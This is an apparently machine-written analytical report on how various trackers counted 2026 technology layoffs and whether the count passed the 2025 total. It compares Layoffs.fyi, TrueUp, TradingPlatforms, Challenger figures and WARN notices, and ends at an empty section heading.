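# Tech Layoffs in 2026: How the Count Passed the 2025 Total by August

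## What was reported in August 2026 and the terms needed to read it

In early August 2026, several news sites reported that technology companies worldwide had laid off more people since January than in all of 2025. Their figures came from Layoffs.fyi's *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker*, which the startup founder Roger Lee has kept since 2020. A tracker is a running count of layoffs compiled from news reports, company statements or legal notices. On 6 August, the tracker listed 125,759 workers laid off at 264 companies in 2026, compared with 122,606 workers at 278 companies in all of 2025, according to AlgeriaTech (2026), an Algerian technology news site. In a layoff, an employer ends a job for business reasons, not because of the worker's conduct.

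The count had passed the 2025 total before August began. On 2 August, Notebookcheck's *Tech layoffs in 2026 have already surpassed last year's total* (2026) reported more than 124,000 layoffs in the first seven months of the year, against roughly 122,000 in all of 2025. PCWPlus' *A technológiai ipart sújtó leépítések mértéke már most túllépte a tavalyi végeredményt*, a Hungarian article published the same day, made the same comparison. The 2025 total had therefore already been passed when Zillow, Etsy and TikTok made cuts in the first week of August, although AlgeriaTech describes those cuts as the ones that pushed 2026 past 2025. The cuts did bring the milestone wider attention. Semjonova's *2026 Tech Layoffs Already Exceed the 2025 Total* (2026) reported it on 6 August on Salesforce Ben, a trade site for people who work with Salesforce's business software. A week later the count had reached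 126,305, according to 凤凰网's *截至今年8月，科技行业裁员12.6万人已超去年全年* (2026), a Chinese news portal's item relaying a report from the American site Futurism.

The outlets focused on different companies. Notebookcheck attributed most of the layoffs to Oracle, Amazon, Dell and Meta, with cuts in the hundreds at smaller firms such as Workday, GitLab and Robinhood. Semjonova highlighted Salesforce, Oracle and ServiceNow. Fast Company's *Tech layoffs August update* (2026) focused on that week's news: more than 500 jobs cut at Zillow, 250 at a TikTok office in Nashville, about 220 at Etsy and 52 at Google. Notebookcheck listed the causes as heavy spending on AI infrastructure, overhiring after the pandemic and the wish to remove bureaucracy, while Semjonova listed changing budgets, "socioeconomic turmoil" and AI. The companies in Fast Company's roundup mostly cited efficiency and reorganisation.

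By 2 September the count had fallen to 123,305 workers in 289 companies, only 699 more than the 2025 total, according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026). In under four weeks the list had gained 25 companies but lost about 2,500 workers, which makes sense only if Lee had revised earlier entries or one of the outlets had copied a number wrongly. The September figure is exactly 3,000 below the mid-August one, which could reflect a correction to one large entry or an error in a single digit.

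The milestone is also specific to this one tracker. TrueUp, a job search platform that keeps its own count, had recorded 174,721 people laid off in 2026 by early August. AlgeriaTech took this as corroboration because TrueUp's daily average had risen from 674 in 2025 to 787. But TrueUp's total for 2025 was about 246,000, as CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) reported in May, so its 2026 count was still some 71,000 short. Another count, from the site TradingPlatforms, was 163,427 on 8 August, according to IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026) (a lakh is 100,000). Trackers differ in which companies they include and which kinds of cut they count.

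### The yearly totals

The 2025 total that 2026 passed was comparatively low. The table gives totals from Layoffs.fyi. The 2022 and 2023 totals come from IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025), a post on an engineers' society's blog. The 2024 total comes from NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026), and the last two rows come from AlgeriaTech. The right-hand column is calculated by division.

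| Year | Layoffs | Companies | Layoffs per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 164,969 | 1,061 | 155 |
| 2023 | 262,682 | 1,186 | 221 |
| 2024 | 152,922 | 551 | 278 |
| 2025 | 122,606 | 278 | 441 |
| 2026, to 6 August | 125,759 | 264 | 476 |

On these totals, 2026 had fewer than half as many layoffs by August as 2023, although AlgeriaTech called it "the worst year on record for the sector". Semjonova was more careful, and wrote that 2026 would probably not be the worst year since 2022 but might overtake 2024 and perhaps 2022 itself. The table also shows that the average layoff grew, whereas AlgeriaTech maintained that it had shrunk. In 2022 more than a thousand companies cut about 155 jobs each, while in 2025 and 2026 fewer than three hundred companies cut well over 400 each. Even the lower September count averages about 427 per company. Because the total covers so few employers, a change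 to one large entry can shift it noticeably.

The totals for finished years also change. Morris (2023), in *There's only one time tech layoffs have ever happened faster*, gave the 2022 figure as 153,160 just after the year ended, about 12,000 below the later total. For 2025, NerdWallet gives 122,549 in 257 companies, AlgeriaTech gives 122,606 in 278, and TBS's *Global tech companies with the highest layoffs*, which uses data up to 16 March 2026, gives 124,201 in 271. Infinity Compliance (2026) also attributes that last number to Layoffs.fyi. If the 2025 total is 124,201, the count of 2 September had not passed it. It seems fairest to say that 2026 had roughly equalled 2025 by late summer, with four months to go.

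That is still a fast pace, and the date on which each year reached 100,000 layoffs shows this more clearly than the narrow lead does. Semjonova writes that 2025 reached that total only in late October, and 2026 about two months before her article, in early June, which would put 2026 four months ahead. Reports from the time give an earlier date for 2026. LatestLY's *Tech Layoffs 2026* (2026) cited a Layoffs.fyi count of 101,550 workers at 120 companies, and on 11 May LatestLY reported 102,695 at 130. Nation Thailand (2026), using figures that the data company Statista drew from Layoffs.fyi, also gives early May. The lead over 2025 was therefore more than five months. TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026) reported a total above 100,000 on 22 May, but it used TrueUp's higher count. The pace was faster in 2023, when companies had laid off more than 160,000 people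 by the end of March.

Most of the 2026 layoffs came early in the year. Nation Thailand reports about 81,700 in the first quarter, two thirds of the 2025 total, compared with about 27,000 to 37,000 per quarter in 2025. May was also high, with 28,889 layoffs compared with 10,577 in May 2025. IANS's *Tech layoffs cross 1 lakh in 2026 so far* (2026) put the running total at 116,739 on 6 June, and it rose by only about 9,000 over the next two months.

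A projection of about 210,000 layoffs for the full year circulated with the milestone. AlgeriaTech reports it and credits it to Layoffs.fyi. Extending the average pace of January to early August over twelve months gives the same figure. If layoffs instead continued at the pace of June and July, the year would end at about 147,000, slightly below 2024. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, since a single large employer can add 10,000 or more layoffs in a day, but the higher one assumes a repeat of the first quarter.

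### The hiring boom and the cuts that followed

The peak of 2023 followed a period of very fast hiring. The industry at first lost jobs in the pandemic, about 70,000 between March and December 2020, according to Morris (2023) in *Tech layoffs in 2023 are already one-third of last year’s number*. But with millions of people working from home, demand for software and online services surged, and companies large and small hired to meet it (Fortune, 2023). Google's parent company, Alphabet, grew its workforce by 14% in 2020 and 15% in 2021, a total of 31% over the two years.

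The reversal began in 2022. Snap, which makes Snapchat, laid off 20% of its staff that August. In November, Meta laid off 11,000 people, about 13% of its workforce, the ride-hailing company Lyft cut 13%, and Twitter cut about half of its 7,500 employees after Elon Musk bought it. Fortune (2023) listed these layoffs and many others. Alphabet followed on 20 January 2023 with 12,000 job cuts, or 6% of its workforce. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took "full responsibility" for them (Fortune, 2023). That announcement brought Layoffs.fyi's count for 2023 to 54,101 in less than three weeks.

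Even so, the cuts reversed only part of the boom. A company that grows 31% and then cuts 6% is still much larger than before, and Fortune reported in January 2023 that most tech companies were still far bigger than three years earlier. Overhiring could therefore still be a plausible reason for layoffs years later, and companies were still citing it in 2026.

JBizNews' *Tech Has Cut Nearly 100,000 Jobs in 2026* (2026) contrasts the 2026 layoffs with those of 2022 and 2023. Companies in the earlier wave largely blamed overhiring and rising interest rates, while many of those cutting jobs in 2026 were highly profitable, had growing revenue and were automating more of their work. The difference in profits is real, but it does not by itself establish that automation caused the layoffs, because a profitable company can also cut staff to correct old hiring decisions or to free money for something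 else.

### What the numbers can refer to

News reports often use "layoffs", "job cuts" and "roles eliminated" interchangeably. An announced job cut is a reduction that an employer says it will make. The employer may take months to carry it out or never complete it, and it may include vacant posts. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, wrote that US-based employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026. That figure covers planned cuts across all industries, not the number of people who lost their jobs that month. TrueUp's count combines people whom companies have already laid off with people included in announced cuts.

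Headcount is the number of people a company employs on a given date. It can fall without layoffs through attrition, when people resign or retire and the company does not replace them. The European chipmaker STMicroelectronics expected about 2,000 of its 5,000 job cuts to come from attrition, IEEE ComSoc reported. Counting all 5,000 as layoffs would overstate the layoffs by about two thirds. A count of eliminated positions can also include vacancies. In spring 2026, Meta told about 8,000 employees that it would eliminate their roles and left 6,000 open positions unfilled, according to LatestLY. Meta thus gave up about 14,000 positions, of which about 8,000 were filled.

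A WARN notice, named after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, is the advance notice of a large layoff that US law requires many employers to give. These notices are more exact than press statements, but each covers particular workplaces, so a single notice can capture a small part of a company's cuts. Zillow's notice in Washington state listed 91 of the more than 500 jobs the company was cutting, GeekWire (2026) reported. NextChapter's *Layoffs This Week*, a tracker that uses such notices, counts each one under the date the employer sent it. Because a state may publish the notice days later, the totals for recent weeks can still grow.

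The term "capital expenditure" also appears in nearly every account of the 2026 layoffs. It means spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, data centres and chips. Wages are mostly a running cost, which a company pays every year. Both come out of the same cash, which is why reporters often mention Meta's job cuts alongside the $135 billion it pledged for capital expenditure.

The number of job cuts a company announces can differ from both the number of people it lays off and the fall in its headcount. Norbury Systems, an invented company, employs 10,000 people on 1 January. In February its chief executive announces that it will eliminate 1,000 jobs by the end of the year. Of these, 150 are vacancies that Norbury stops trying to fill, and 250 belong to people who resign or retire during the year and whom it does not replace. It lays off the people in the remaining 600. It also hires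 300 engineers for a new product, so its headcount on 31 December is 10,000 − 250 − 600 + 300 = 9,450.

A reporter who covers the announcement writes that Norbury is cutting 1,000 jobs. Another, who asks in December how many people the company laid off, writes 600, and a third, who compares its annual reports, finds 550 fewer employees. All three figures are correct and describe the same reorganisation. If a tracker recorded 1,000 in February and corrected it to 600 in December, its total would fall by 400 even though Norbury had rehired no one.

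## Counts compiled from news reports: why they ranged from 123,000 to 175,000

The three reporters covering Norbury Systems had different numbers, all correct, because each counted something different. People who count layoffs across the whole tech industry face the same choices hundreds of times a year, and in late summer 2026 their totals ranged from about 123,000 to over 175,000. They work mostly from the same news reports and company statements, but their totals differ because they disagree about which employers are tech companies, how to treat an announced plan, and what to do when a company gives no exact number.

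### How a layoff enters Layoffs.fyi

Lee began the list in March 2020 to help people who had lost their jobs find companies that were hiring. It has since grown to more than 4,400 layoffs at over 2,900 companies. A new entry can begin with a news report, a company announcement or a message from a reader, since Layoffs.fyi invites visitors on its front page to point out anything missing. Under the site's published method, a layoff qualifies if the media have reported it, the company has announced it or Lee can verify it in some other way. Each entry links to its source. The site excludes rumours because "accuracy takes priority over completeness".

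In Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker*, a companion table on the same site, each row has columns for the company, the number of employees, the percentage of staff, the date and the source. If a company discloses only a percentage, Lee can list it and leave the number blank, but the entry then adds nothing to the total. Another compiler might estimate the number by multiplying the percentage by the company's last known headcount.

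Some credible reports of layoffs give no number to add to a count. In August 2026, Business Insider saw an internal Oracle document that asked managers for lists of people to lay off before 1 September, with some teams facing double-digit percentage cuts. Oracle declined to comment, according to *Tech is shedding jobs faster than last year* (2026), a post by .TECH, a company that sells web addresses. The report gave no total for Oracle as a whole.

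Lee calls the resulting count a likely undercount because many layoffs never reach the press. That is surely true of small companies, which can let six people go without any news coverage. It is less certain for the large employers that make up most of the 2026 total. Their layoffs make the news within hours, and the count may overstate some of them if the first number reported includes vacancies or people who later resign.

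### TrueUp's higher count

TrueUp's count includes announced cuts and non-technical jobs, such as recruiters at software companies. Gonzales (2026) warned readers in TechRepublic's *Tech Layoffs 2026* not to treat the total as a count of completed layoffs or of technical jobs.

Like TrueUp, Layoffs.fyi accepts company announcements and counts everyone a tech company lays off, so announced cuts alone cannot explain why TrueUp's total was about 49,000 higher in early August. TrueUp's wider coverage probably explains more of the gap. It had listed 520 separate layoffs by then, according to AlgeriaTech, while Layoffs.fyi listed 264 companies. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a company that cuts twice appears twice in TrueUp's.

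The trackers also differ on large layoffs. TrueUp put Oracle's March layoff at 30,000 people, CFO Brew reported, while Layoffs.fyi's figure for Oracle on 2 September was close to 21,000, according to Free Press Journal. Oracle alone accounts for about 9,000 of the difference between the two totals.

The figure a tracker uses for a single employer can affect its total more than a strict rule about all the others. SkillSyncer, a smaller tracker, leaves out every layoff for which only a percentage is known, which should make its total low. Yet Voronoi's *Tech Sector Has Cut 100,000 Jobs in 2026; Bigger Wave Still Coming* (2026) reported that SkillSyncer had counted 100,443 people at 143 companies for the first four months of 2026. Layoffs.fyi had just over 92,000 at about 98 companies on 23 April, according to NerdWallet. SkillSyncer had entered 30,254 layoffs for Oracle, about three fifths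 of its total for March.

### The compilations by TradingPlatforms and RationalFX

Two British financial firms also publish totals that news sites often quote. TradingPlatforms connects customers with brokers, and RationalFX deals in foreign exchange. For its June analysis, TradingPlatforms drew on TrueUp, Layoffs.fyi, the news site TechCrunch and several databases of WARN notices, according to HR Dive (2026). ChannelNews' *AI Sparks Massive Layoffs In the Profitable Tech Sector* (2026) lists the same sources for RationalFX. The firms also describe their methods in nearly identical words, citing announcements, WARN notices and independent reports.

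Totals from these compilations are therefore poor confirmation of the trackers they draw on. If TrueUp's figure for Oracle is too high, a compilation that uses TrueUp can repeat the error, and readers may take its similar total as support for TrueUp's. Slashdot's *Global Tech-Sector Layoffs Surpass 244,000 In 2025*, citing Network World, gives RationalFX's count for 2025 as 244,851. IBTimes UK's *Tech Layoffs Surge to 59,000 in 2026* (2026) gives TrueUp's as 245,953. The two differ by less than 0.5%, probably because they share a source.

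Compilers who combine lists may also count some people twice. Zillow announced 500 or more job cuts, and its notice in Washington state covered 91 of the same people. A compiler who missed the overlap would count at least 591. Matching records is much harder for a company such as Oracle, which cut jobs in several rounds and several countries.

TradingPlatforms assigns each layoff to the country where the employer has its headquarters, so its figure for the United States can include jobs lost in other countries. By mid-August it had counted 133,853 job cuts at companies based in the United States, 81.2% of its total, according to IT Edge News (2026). That figure includes 15,000 cuts at Cognizant, an American company that runs computer systems for other businesses. Compare the Cloud's *Tech Sector Hits 154,000 Layoffs in H1 2026* (2026) describes the Cognizant cuts as mostly in India.

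Cognizant is also the clearest case of a plan that TradingPlatforms counted as layoffs. The 15,000 are part of Project Leap, a cost programme that Cognizant expects to reduce its workforce. TradingPlatforms nevertheless wrote in August that all 164,864 people in its total had "already lost their jobs", although the same release described the American cuts as announced. Announcements alone don't establish that the cuts have already happened.

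### Which companies, which cuts and which year

All four counts use "tech" loosely, and it is hard to identify a rule for including companies that sets any one count apart. Lee's list includes ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, the telecoms supplier Ericsson, the electric car maker Lucid Motors and the food delivery service Zomato. Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026) shows that TradingPlatforms includes the Australian telephone company Telstra and Gambling.com, which sends customers to online betting sites. RationalFX counted the lighting and sensor maker ams Osram. The October cuts that Gonzales lists alongside TrueUp's total include those at Netflix and the video game publisher Electronic Arts.

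TradingPlatforms' total on 12 August was about 38,500 higher than the Layoffs.fyi count reported the next day. Cognizant's 15,000 job cuts would account for almost two fifths of that gap, since the company is not among the large Layoffs.fyi entries that Free Press Journal lists. IANS gave TradingPlatforms' total for IT services as 16,756, so if Cognizant falls under that heading, the other companies in the category cut fewer than 2,000 jobs combined.

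The difference runs the other way for Dell, which Layoffs.fyi lists with 11,000 layoffs. That number would have put Dell fourth on TradingPlatforms' list at the start of July, but the top five then were Oracle, Amazon, Cognizant, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Tech layoffs near 154,000 in 2026 amid AI restructuring* (Dayanand, 2026). TradingPlatforms must have left Dell out or entered a much smaller number. The lists disagree by more than their totals suggest because some of the differences cancel out.

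Voluntary departures are also hard to classify. In April, Microsoft offered a buyout to 7% of its American workforce, which IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts* (2026) describes as a way to trim the payroll before turning to layoffs. Employees who accept a buyout leave jobs that the company wanted to end, but they have not been laid off. The Layoffs.fyi figure for Microsoft on 2 September, roughly 4,800, is the size of the round that the company announced in July, so Lee appears to have excluded the buyout.

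The counts also don't subtract hiring. In IT Edge News' *Cloud and SaaS companies account for 28,000 of April's 80,000 tech layoffs* (2026), TradingPlatforms analyst Stanislava Savisheva said that many of the jobs cut are "being rebuilt differently, sometimes offshore or under new roles". A company that lays off 1,000 people in one country and hires 1,000 in another still adds 1,000 to every total.

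Annual totals also depend on the year to which each layoff is assigned. Amazon cut 14,000 jobs in October 2025 and about 16,000 more in January 2026, in what Compare the Cloud calls two phases of one downsizing. Trackers date each phase separately, so they count the first in 2025 and the second in 2026. If Amazon had announced both in October and Lee had dated them accordingly, the Layoffs.fyi totals would have been about 138,600 for 2025 and 109,800 for 2026 up to 6 August. The 2026 count would not yet have passed the 2025 total, even though the same people would have lost their jobs.

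### Each count beside its own 2025 total

Because definitions and coverage differ, a count can be fairly compared only with an earlier total from the same tracker. The table does this for the two trackers and, as far as possible, for TradingPlatforms. Dayanand compared TradingPlatforms' figures with 246,000 layoffs for 2025, and Oman Observer used 245,000. Those are the rounded totals of TrueUp and RationalFX, so TradingPlatforms may not have its own 2025 count. TrueUp's 1 September figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Over 175,000 tech jobs cut in 2026* (2026) and fits the rest of TrueUp's series.

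| Tracker | Date in 2026 | Layoffs in 2026 | Total for 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi | Mid-August | 126,488 | 122,606 | +3,882 |
| Layoffs.fyi | 2 September | 123,305 | 122,606 | +699 |
| TradingPlatforms | 8 August | 163,427 | about 246,000 | about −83,000 |
| TradingPlatforms | 12 August | 164,864 | about 246,000 | about −81,000 |
| TrueUp | 1 September | over 175,000 | 245,953 | about −71,000 |
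| TrueUp | 23 October | 196,349 | 245,953 | −49,604 |

Only Layoffs.fyi had passed its own 2025 total. Comparing one tracker's 2026 count with the other's 2025 total gives a meaningless result. TrueUp's September count was 43% higher than the Layoffs.fyi total for 2025, while the Layoffs.fyi count for 2026 was half of TrueUp's 2025 total.

.TECH made a subtler version of this mistake in August. It used the Layoffs.fyi count of 126,488 as its headline total, then said companies were cutting roughly 763 people per day, up from 674 the year before. At 763 a day, layoffs would have reached 126,488 in mid-June, after about 166 days. The daily rates match TrueUp's figures instead. TrueUp's 245,953 layoffs in 2025 work out to 674 a day, and 763 a day from January to mid-August comes to about 173,000. The Layoffs.fyi figures give roughly 557 a day in 2026 and 336 in 2025. The rates .TECH reported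 therefore show an increase of 13%, while the Layoffs.fyi rates show one of about 66%.

One tracker's figures cannot be converted into another's with a simple multiplier. TrueUp had twice as many layoffs as Layoffs.fyi for 2025 but only about 1.4 times as many for 2026 up to early August, so the two trackers differ considerably on how 2026 compares with the year before. The ratio may have fallen because a larger share of the 2026 layoffs came from famous companies, which no tracker misses, while TrueUp's extra coverage matters most for less prominent ones.

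By late October, the counts may have differed on whether layoffs were running ahead of 2025. In August, TrueUp's daily average for 2026 was well above its average for 2025. By 23 October, with 81% of the year gone, its count had reached 80% of the 2025 total and its daily average had fallen to 663. On TrueUp's figures, layoffs in 2026 were unusually heavy early in the year, but by October the overall pace was about the same as in 2025.

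### The fall in the Layoffs.fyi count

Between mid-August and 2 September, the Layoffs.fyi count fell by 3,183, from 126,488 to 123,305, while the number of companies rose from 274 to 289. If both published counts are right, Lee must have removed more than 3,183 layoffs from existing entries. The September count could be a misprint, but that looks less likely because correcting the most obvious error, a 3 in place of a 6, would give 126,305, which is still below the mid-August count despite the added companies.

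It is unknown which entries changed. Free Press Journal reported the lower count without mentioning that the total had fallen. A smaller correction, or several, seems more plausible than a cut in Oracle's figure from 30,000 to 21,000, although Oracle is the obvious candidate because published figures for it varied so widely. That cut would have removed 9,000 layoffs, so other companies would have had to add about 6,000 in the same two or three weeks to leave a net fall of 3,183. TrueUp's count, which is usually higher, rose by little more than a thousand at most between early August and 1 September.

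After the fall, the September count exceeded the 2025 total by 699 jobs, or about 0.6%. In the first week of August, Zillow announced 500 cuts and Etsy about 220, for a total of about 720. Without those two announcements, the September count would have been slightly below the 2025 total.

The 2025 total is no more certain, since published versions differ by up to 1,652, more than twice the gap between 2025 and 2026. TechTarget, which uses the highest version, also lists 264,320 layoffs for 2023, about 1,600 more than IEEE ComSoc used. Differences of that size hardly affect whether 2023 was worse than 2026, but they can change which year ranks higher when two totals are less than a thousand apart.

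### The forecasts for the end of the year

Several reports of a running total also included a forecast for the full year, usually made by dividing the count by the number of days so far and multiplying by 365. The table shows forecasts made this way from counts between February and October. Those based on the July and 12 August counts are TradingPlatforms' own, AlgeriaTech credited the 6 August forecast to Layoffs.fyi, and the other four were calculated for this report. The February count comes from *Tech layoffs surge past 30 000 in first weeks of 2026* (Moyo, 2026).

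| Date of count | Compiler | Layoffs so far | Full year at the same average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | RationalFX | 30,700 | about 255,000 |
| Late March | TrueUp | 59,121 | about 257,000 |
| Mid-July | TradingPlatforms | 156,975 | 290,842 |
| 6 August | Layoffs.fyi | 125,759 | about 210,000 |
| 12 August | TradingPlatforms | 164,864 | 268,640 |
| 2 September | Layoffs.fyi | 123,305 | about 184,000 |
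| 23 October | TrueUp | 196,349 | about 242,000 |

IBTimes UK's March forecast was printed as 265,000, but the average of 704 layoffs a day that it cites comes to 256,960 over a year, so the 5 and 6 may have been swapped. Oman Observer described the count of 156,975 as the total for the first half of the year, but the accompanying forecast of 290,842 matches a count covering 197 days, which would date it to 16 July.

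The method assumes that layoffs are spread evenly over the year, but in 2026 they were not. IEEE ComSoc reported that Layoffs.fyi counted 45,800 in March, the highest monthly total in two years. *Oracle and Amazon's AI spending spree coincides with 80,000 global tech layoffs* (IT Edge News, 2026) reported RationalFX's count of about 80,000 for the first quarter. A month like March raises the average, and every later forecast extends that average to the rest of the year. As quieter weeks pass, both the average and the forecast fall. TradingPlatforms' forecast fell from 306,193 in late June to 290,842 in July and 268,640 in August.

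Savisheva acknowledged in August that the pace had "slowed considerably over the summer" and said the forecast depended on the average holding. Between 16 July and 12 August, TradingPlatforms added 7,889 layoffs, or about 292 a day, far below the 736 a day its forecast assumed until December. At the more recent pace, the total for the year would have been about 206,000.

TrueUp's count rose by about 21,000 from 1 September to 23 October, or roughly 400 a day. Layoffs had picked up after the summer, as Savisheva thought they might, but remained far below the average for the year. TradingPlatforms' total would have needed almost 104,000 more layoffs in the last four and a half months to reach the forecast of 268,640. TrueUp's count, which was the higher one in August, was still more than 72,000 short of that forecast with ten weeks left, though this is only indirect evidence for the other trackers.

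The lower forecast of 210,000 also looks too high. To reach it, Lee would have had to add nearly 87,000 layoffs to Layoffs.fyi after 2 September, or about 720 a day. TrueUp added 21,000 over the following seven weeks. Even if Lee had added all of those, the Layoffs.fyi count would have been about 144,000 in late October. Reaching 210,000 would then have taken about 66,000 more layoffs in ten weeks, well above the 45,800 in March. A few large employers could produce much of an autumn wave that size, so one is possible, but TrueUp's count up to 23 October showed no sign of it.

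TrueUp's 2025 total of 245,953 was closer, but matching it would also have required faster layoffs. Tech companies would have had to cut about 720 jobs a day from 24 October to the end of December. At the pace of September and October, TrueUp's count would end the year at about 224,000, about 9% below 2025.

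## US job-cut announcements, legal notices and official statistics

Besides news reports, sources on US job cuts include monthly counts of announcements, legal notices that employers file with the states, and federal surveys of workplaces. The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Blumenfeld reports that technology employers had announced 178,450 job cuts through November 2026, 16% more than in the same months of 2025. Across all industries, the total was 692,510, down 41%.

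Most of that fall came from government. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributed 293,753 cuts in 2025 to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's drive to shrink federal agencies. Excluding government employers, the total through November fell by about 22%. Excluding technology as well, it fell by about 31%, so technology job cuts were moving in the opposite direction from those in the rest of the economy.

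### How Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas adds up the cuts that US-based employers announce and assigns each to one of 30 industries. Like the trackers, it counts plans, whether or not the employer carries them out. CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, warns traders who use the figures that the count does not separate attrition from layoffs and leaves out jobs cut in small batches over a long period. The firm also counts buyouts and early retirement, and employers had announced 10,419 such cuts by August, according to its *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). Lee, by contrast, appears to have kept Microsoft's buyout out of Layoffs.fyi.

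If an employer announces a range or a multi-year plan, the firm records the announced figure. Procter & Gamble, an Ohio-based maker of household goods, said in November 2026 that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. That month, consumer products companies had their highest total since at least 2012, and Ohio's count rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. Much of Ohio's increase probably came from Procter & Gamble's four-year plan.

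The count can also include jobs outside the United States. The firm records each cut at the site of the layoff or at the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement. Amazon's 16,000 company-wide cuts made up most of the 22,291 that technology employers announced in January, according to Trading Economics' *October US Job Cuts Reach 22-Year High*. This helps explain how a count of cuts by US-based employers reached 155,126 by the end of August, when Layoffs.fyi had counted about 123,000 worldwide.

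The firm's industry labels describe employers rather than occupations, so a programmer who loses a job at a bank counts under finance. The same labels apply to its hiring figures, in which technology employers' planned hires rose from 5,570 by August 2025 to 258,599 by the end of that year. Nearly all of the increase must be Amazon's holiday recruitment of 250,000 people, mostly for warehouse and delivery jobs.

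### Technology's total, month by month

The table combines the monthly releases. The technology figures for January and February come from Trading Economics, March from Bloomberg Government's *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026), April from investingLive (2026), May from CME Group, and June and November from Blumenfeld. The July figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), and the September figure from *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷* (李丹, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. October's figure is the November total minus the figures for the other months.

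| Month in 2026 | Technology cuts | Technology, year to date | All industries | Technology's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 22,291 | 22,291 | 108,435 | 21% |
| February | 11,039 | 33,330 | 48,307 | 23% |
| March | 18,720 | 52,050 | 60,620 | 31% |
| April | 33,361 | 85,411 | 83,387 | 40% |
| May | 38,242 | 123,653 | 97,006 | 39% |
| June | 15,503 | 139,156 | 45,849 | 34% |
| July | 9,867 | 149,023 | 33,429 | 30% |
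| August | 6,103 | 155,126 | 52,881 | 12% |
| September | 10,799 | 165,925 | 43,281 | 25% |
| October | 5,576 | 171,501 | 43,994 | 13% |
| November | 6,949 | 178,450 | 75,321 | 9% |

The technology total for all of 2025 was 154,445. The 2026 count was 5,422 short of that at the end of July and 681 above it at the end of August. If employers had announced August's cuts at an even daily rate, the count would have passed the 2025 total around 28 August, at least three weeks after news sites reported the Layoffs.fyi milestone. Some articles round the 2025 figure up. *Last year saw the most layoff announcements since 2020* (McGlauflin, 2026) put it at "more than 155,000", which would leave it unclear whether the 2026 count passed it in August. By the end of September the count was above both figures, and by the end of November it was 24,005 above the 2025 total.

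Whether 2026 has passed the 2025 total depends on which industries count as technology. The firm lists financial technology, telecommunications and electronics separately, although Layoffs.fyi and TradingPlatforms both include telecoms companies. Adding those three industries to technology gives 206,544 cuts for 2025 and 175,460 for January to August 2026. On that wider definition, 2026 was still about 31,000 short at the end of August, mainly because telecommunications companies announced 38,211 cuts in 2025 and had announced only 7,446 in 2026 by then.

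April and May accounted for 40% of the year's technology cuts. Technology employers announced fewer cuts from June to August than in May, and July's total for all industries was the lowest for any month in two years. *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years* (Bramwell, 2026) reported the lowest October total since 2023. Announcements jumped in November, but technology contributed little to the increase.

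As a result, the technology count's lead over 2025 shrank from 83% at the end of June to 52% in August and 16% in November. It fell most in October, because technology employers had announced 33,281 cuts in October 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025). Headlines from June and November could therefore give very different impressions of the same year, even if both used correct figures.

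Challenger's monthly pattern also differs from that of Layoffs.fyi, which peaked in March at 45,800 layoffs. Challenger's March figure for the whole technology industry was 18,720, less than either the 21,000 or the 30,000 that trackers have given for Oracle alone, so it cannot have counted Oracle's layoff at anything near that size that month. When a company cuts jobs without publishing a number, a firm that records announced figures has little to count, while a tracker can use a journalist's estimate.

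### What WARN notices cover and miss

Legal notices avoid some of these problems, because an employer has to name a workplace, a date and a number of people. The federal WARN Act of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of certain closures and layoffs. They must give notice if they close a site or unit and 50 or more people there lose their jobs. If the site stays open, they must give notice when they lay off at least 500 people there, or at least 50 who make up a third or more of its staff. Part-time workers mostly do not count towards these thresholds.

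A large company can cut many jobs without reaching the thresholds for notice under federal law. Suppose Norbury Systems, the invented company from earlier, laid off its 600 people in a single month: 400 at its headquarters, which has a staff of 4,000; 80 at an office of 200; 30 at an office of 60; and 90 in Poland. Federal law requires no notice for the 400 because they are fewer than 500 and only a tenth of the headquarters staff. The 30 are too few, and the law does not cover workplaces abroad. Norbury has to give notice only for the 80.

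State laws can fill part of the gap. In California, an employer with a site of 75 or more people must give notice if it lays off 50 or more of them within a 30-day period, regardless of their share of the staff. If Norbury's headquarters were in California, its notices would cover 480 people instead of 80. Differences between states' notices therefore partly reflect differences in their laws.

The California threshold may have kept smaller layoffs out of a September 2026 count for the San Francisco Bay Area. Technology companies there announced 1,196 permanent job cuts in the first weeks of the month, according to 商傳媒's *舊金山灣區科技業九月裁員逾千人 年至今已砍近1.4萬職位* (2026), a Taiwanese article relaying a local report. All the cuts came from five employers: Oracle (441), Uber (390), PayPal (251), the manufacturer LeeMah Electronics (62) and Intel (52). At least one other technology company in the region probably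 laid off 20 or 30 people that month, but layoffs that small would be missing if the list came from WARN notices, as its detail suggests.

Rolling cuts are even harder to see. Federal law adds together groups laid off at one site within 90 days, unless the employer can show that the layoffs had separate causes. An employer that lets 40 people go every four months can stay below the threshold indefinitely. The jobs site Glassdoor calls small cuts that continue through the year "forever layoffs". Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2025) wrote in *The ‘forever layoffs’ era hits a recession trigger* that most of them escaped the headlines. They would also be missing from Challenger's count and most trackers.

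### Actual layoffs and net job losses

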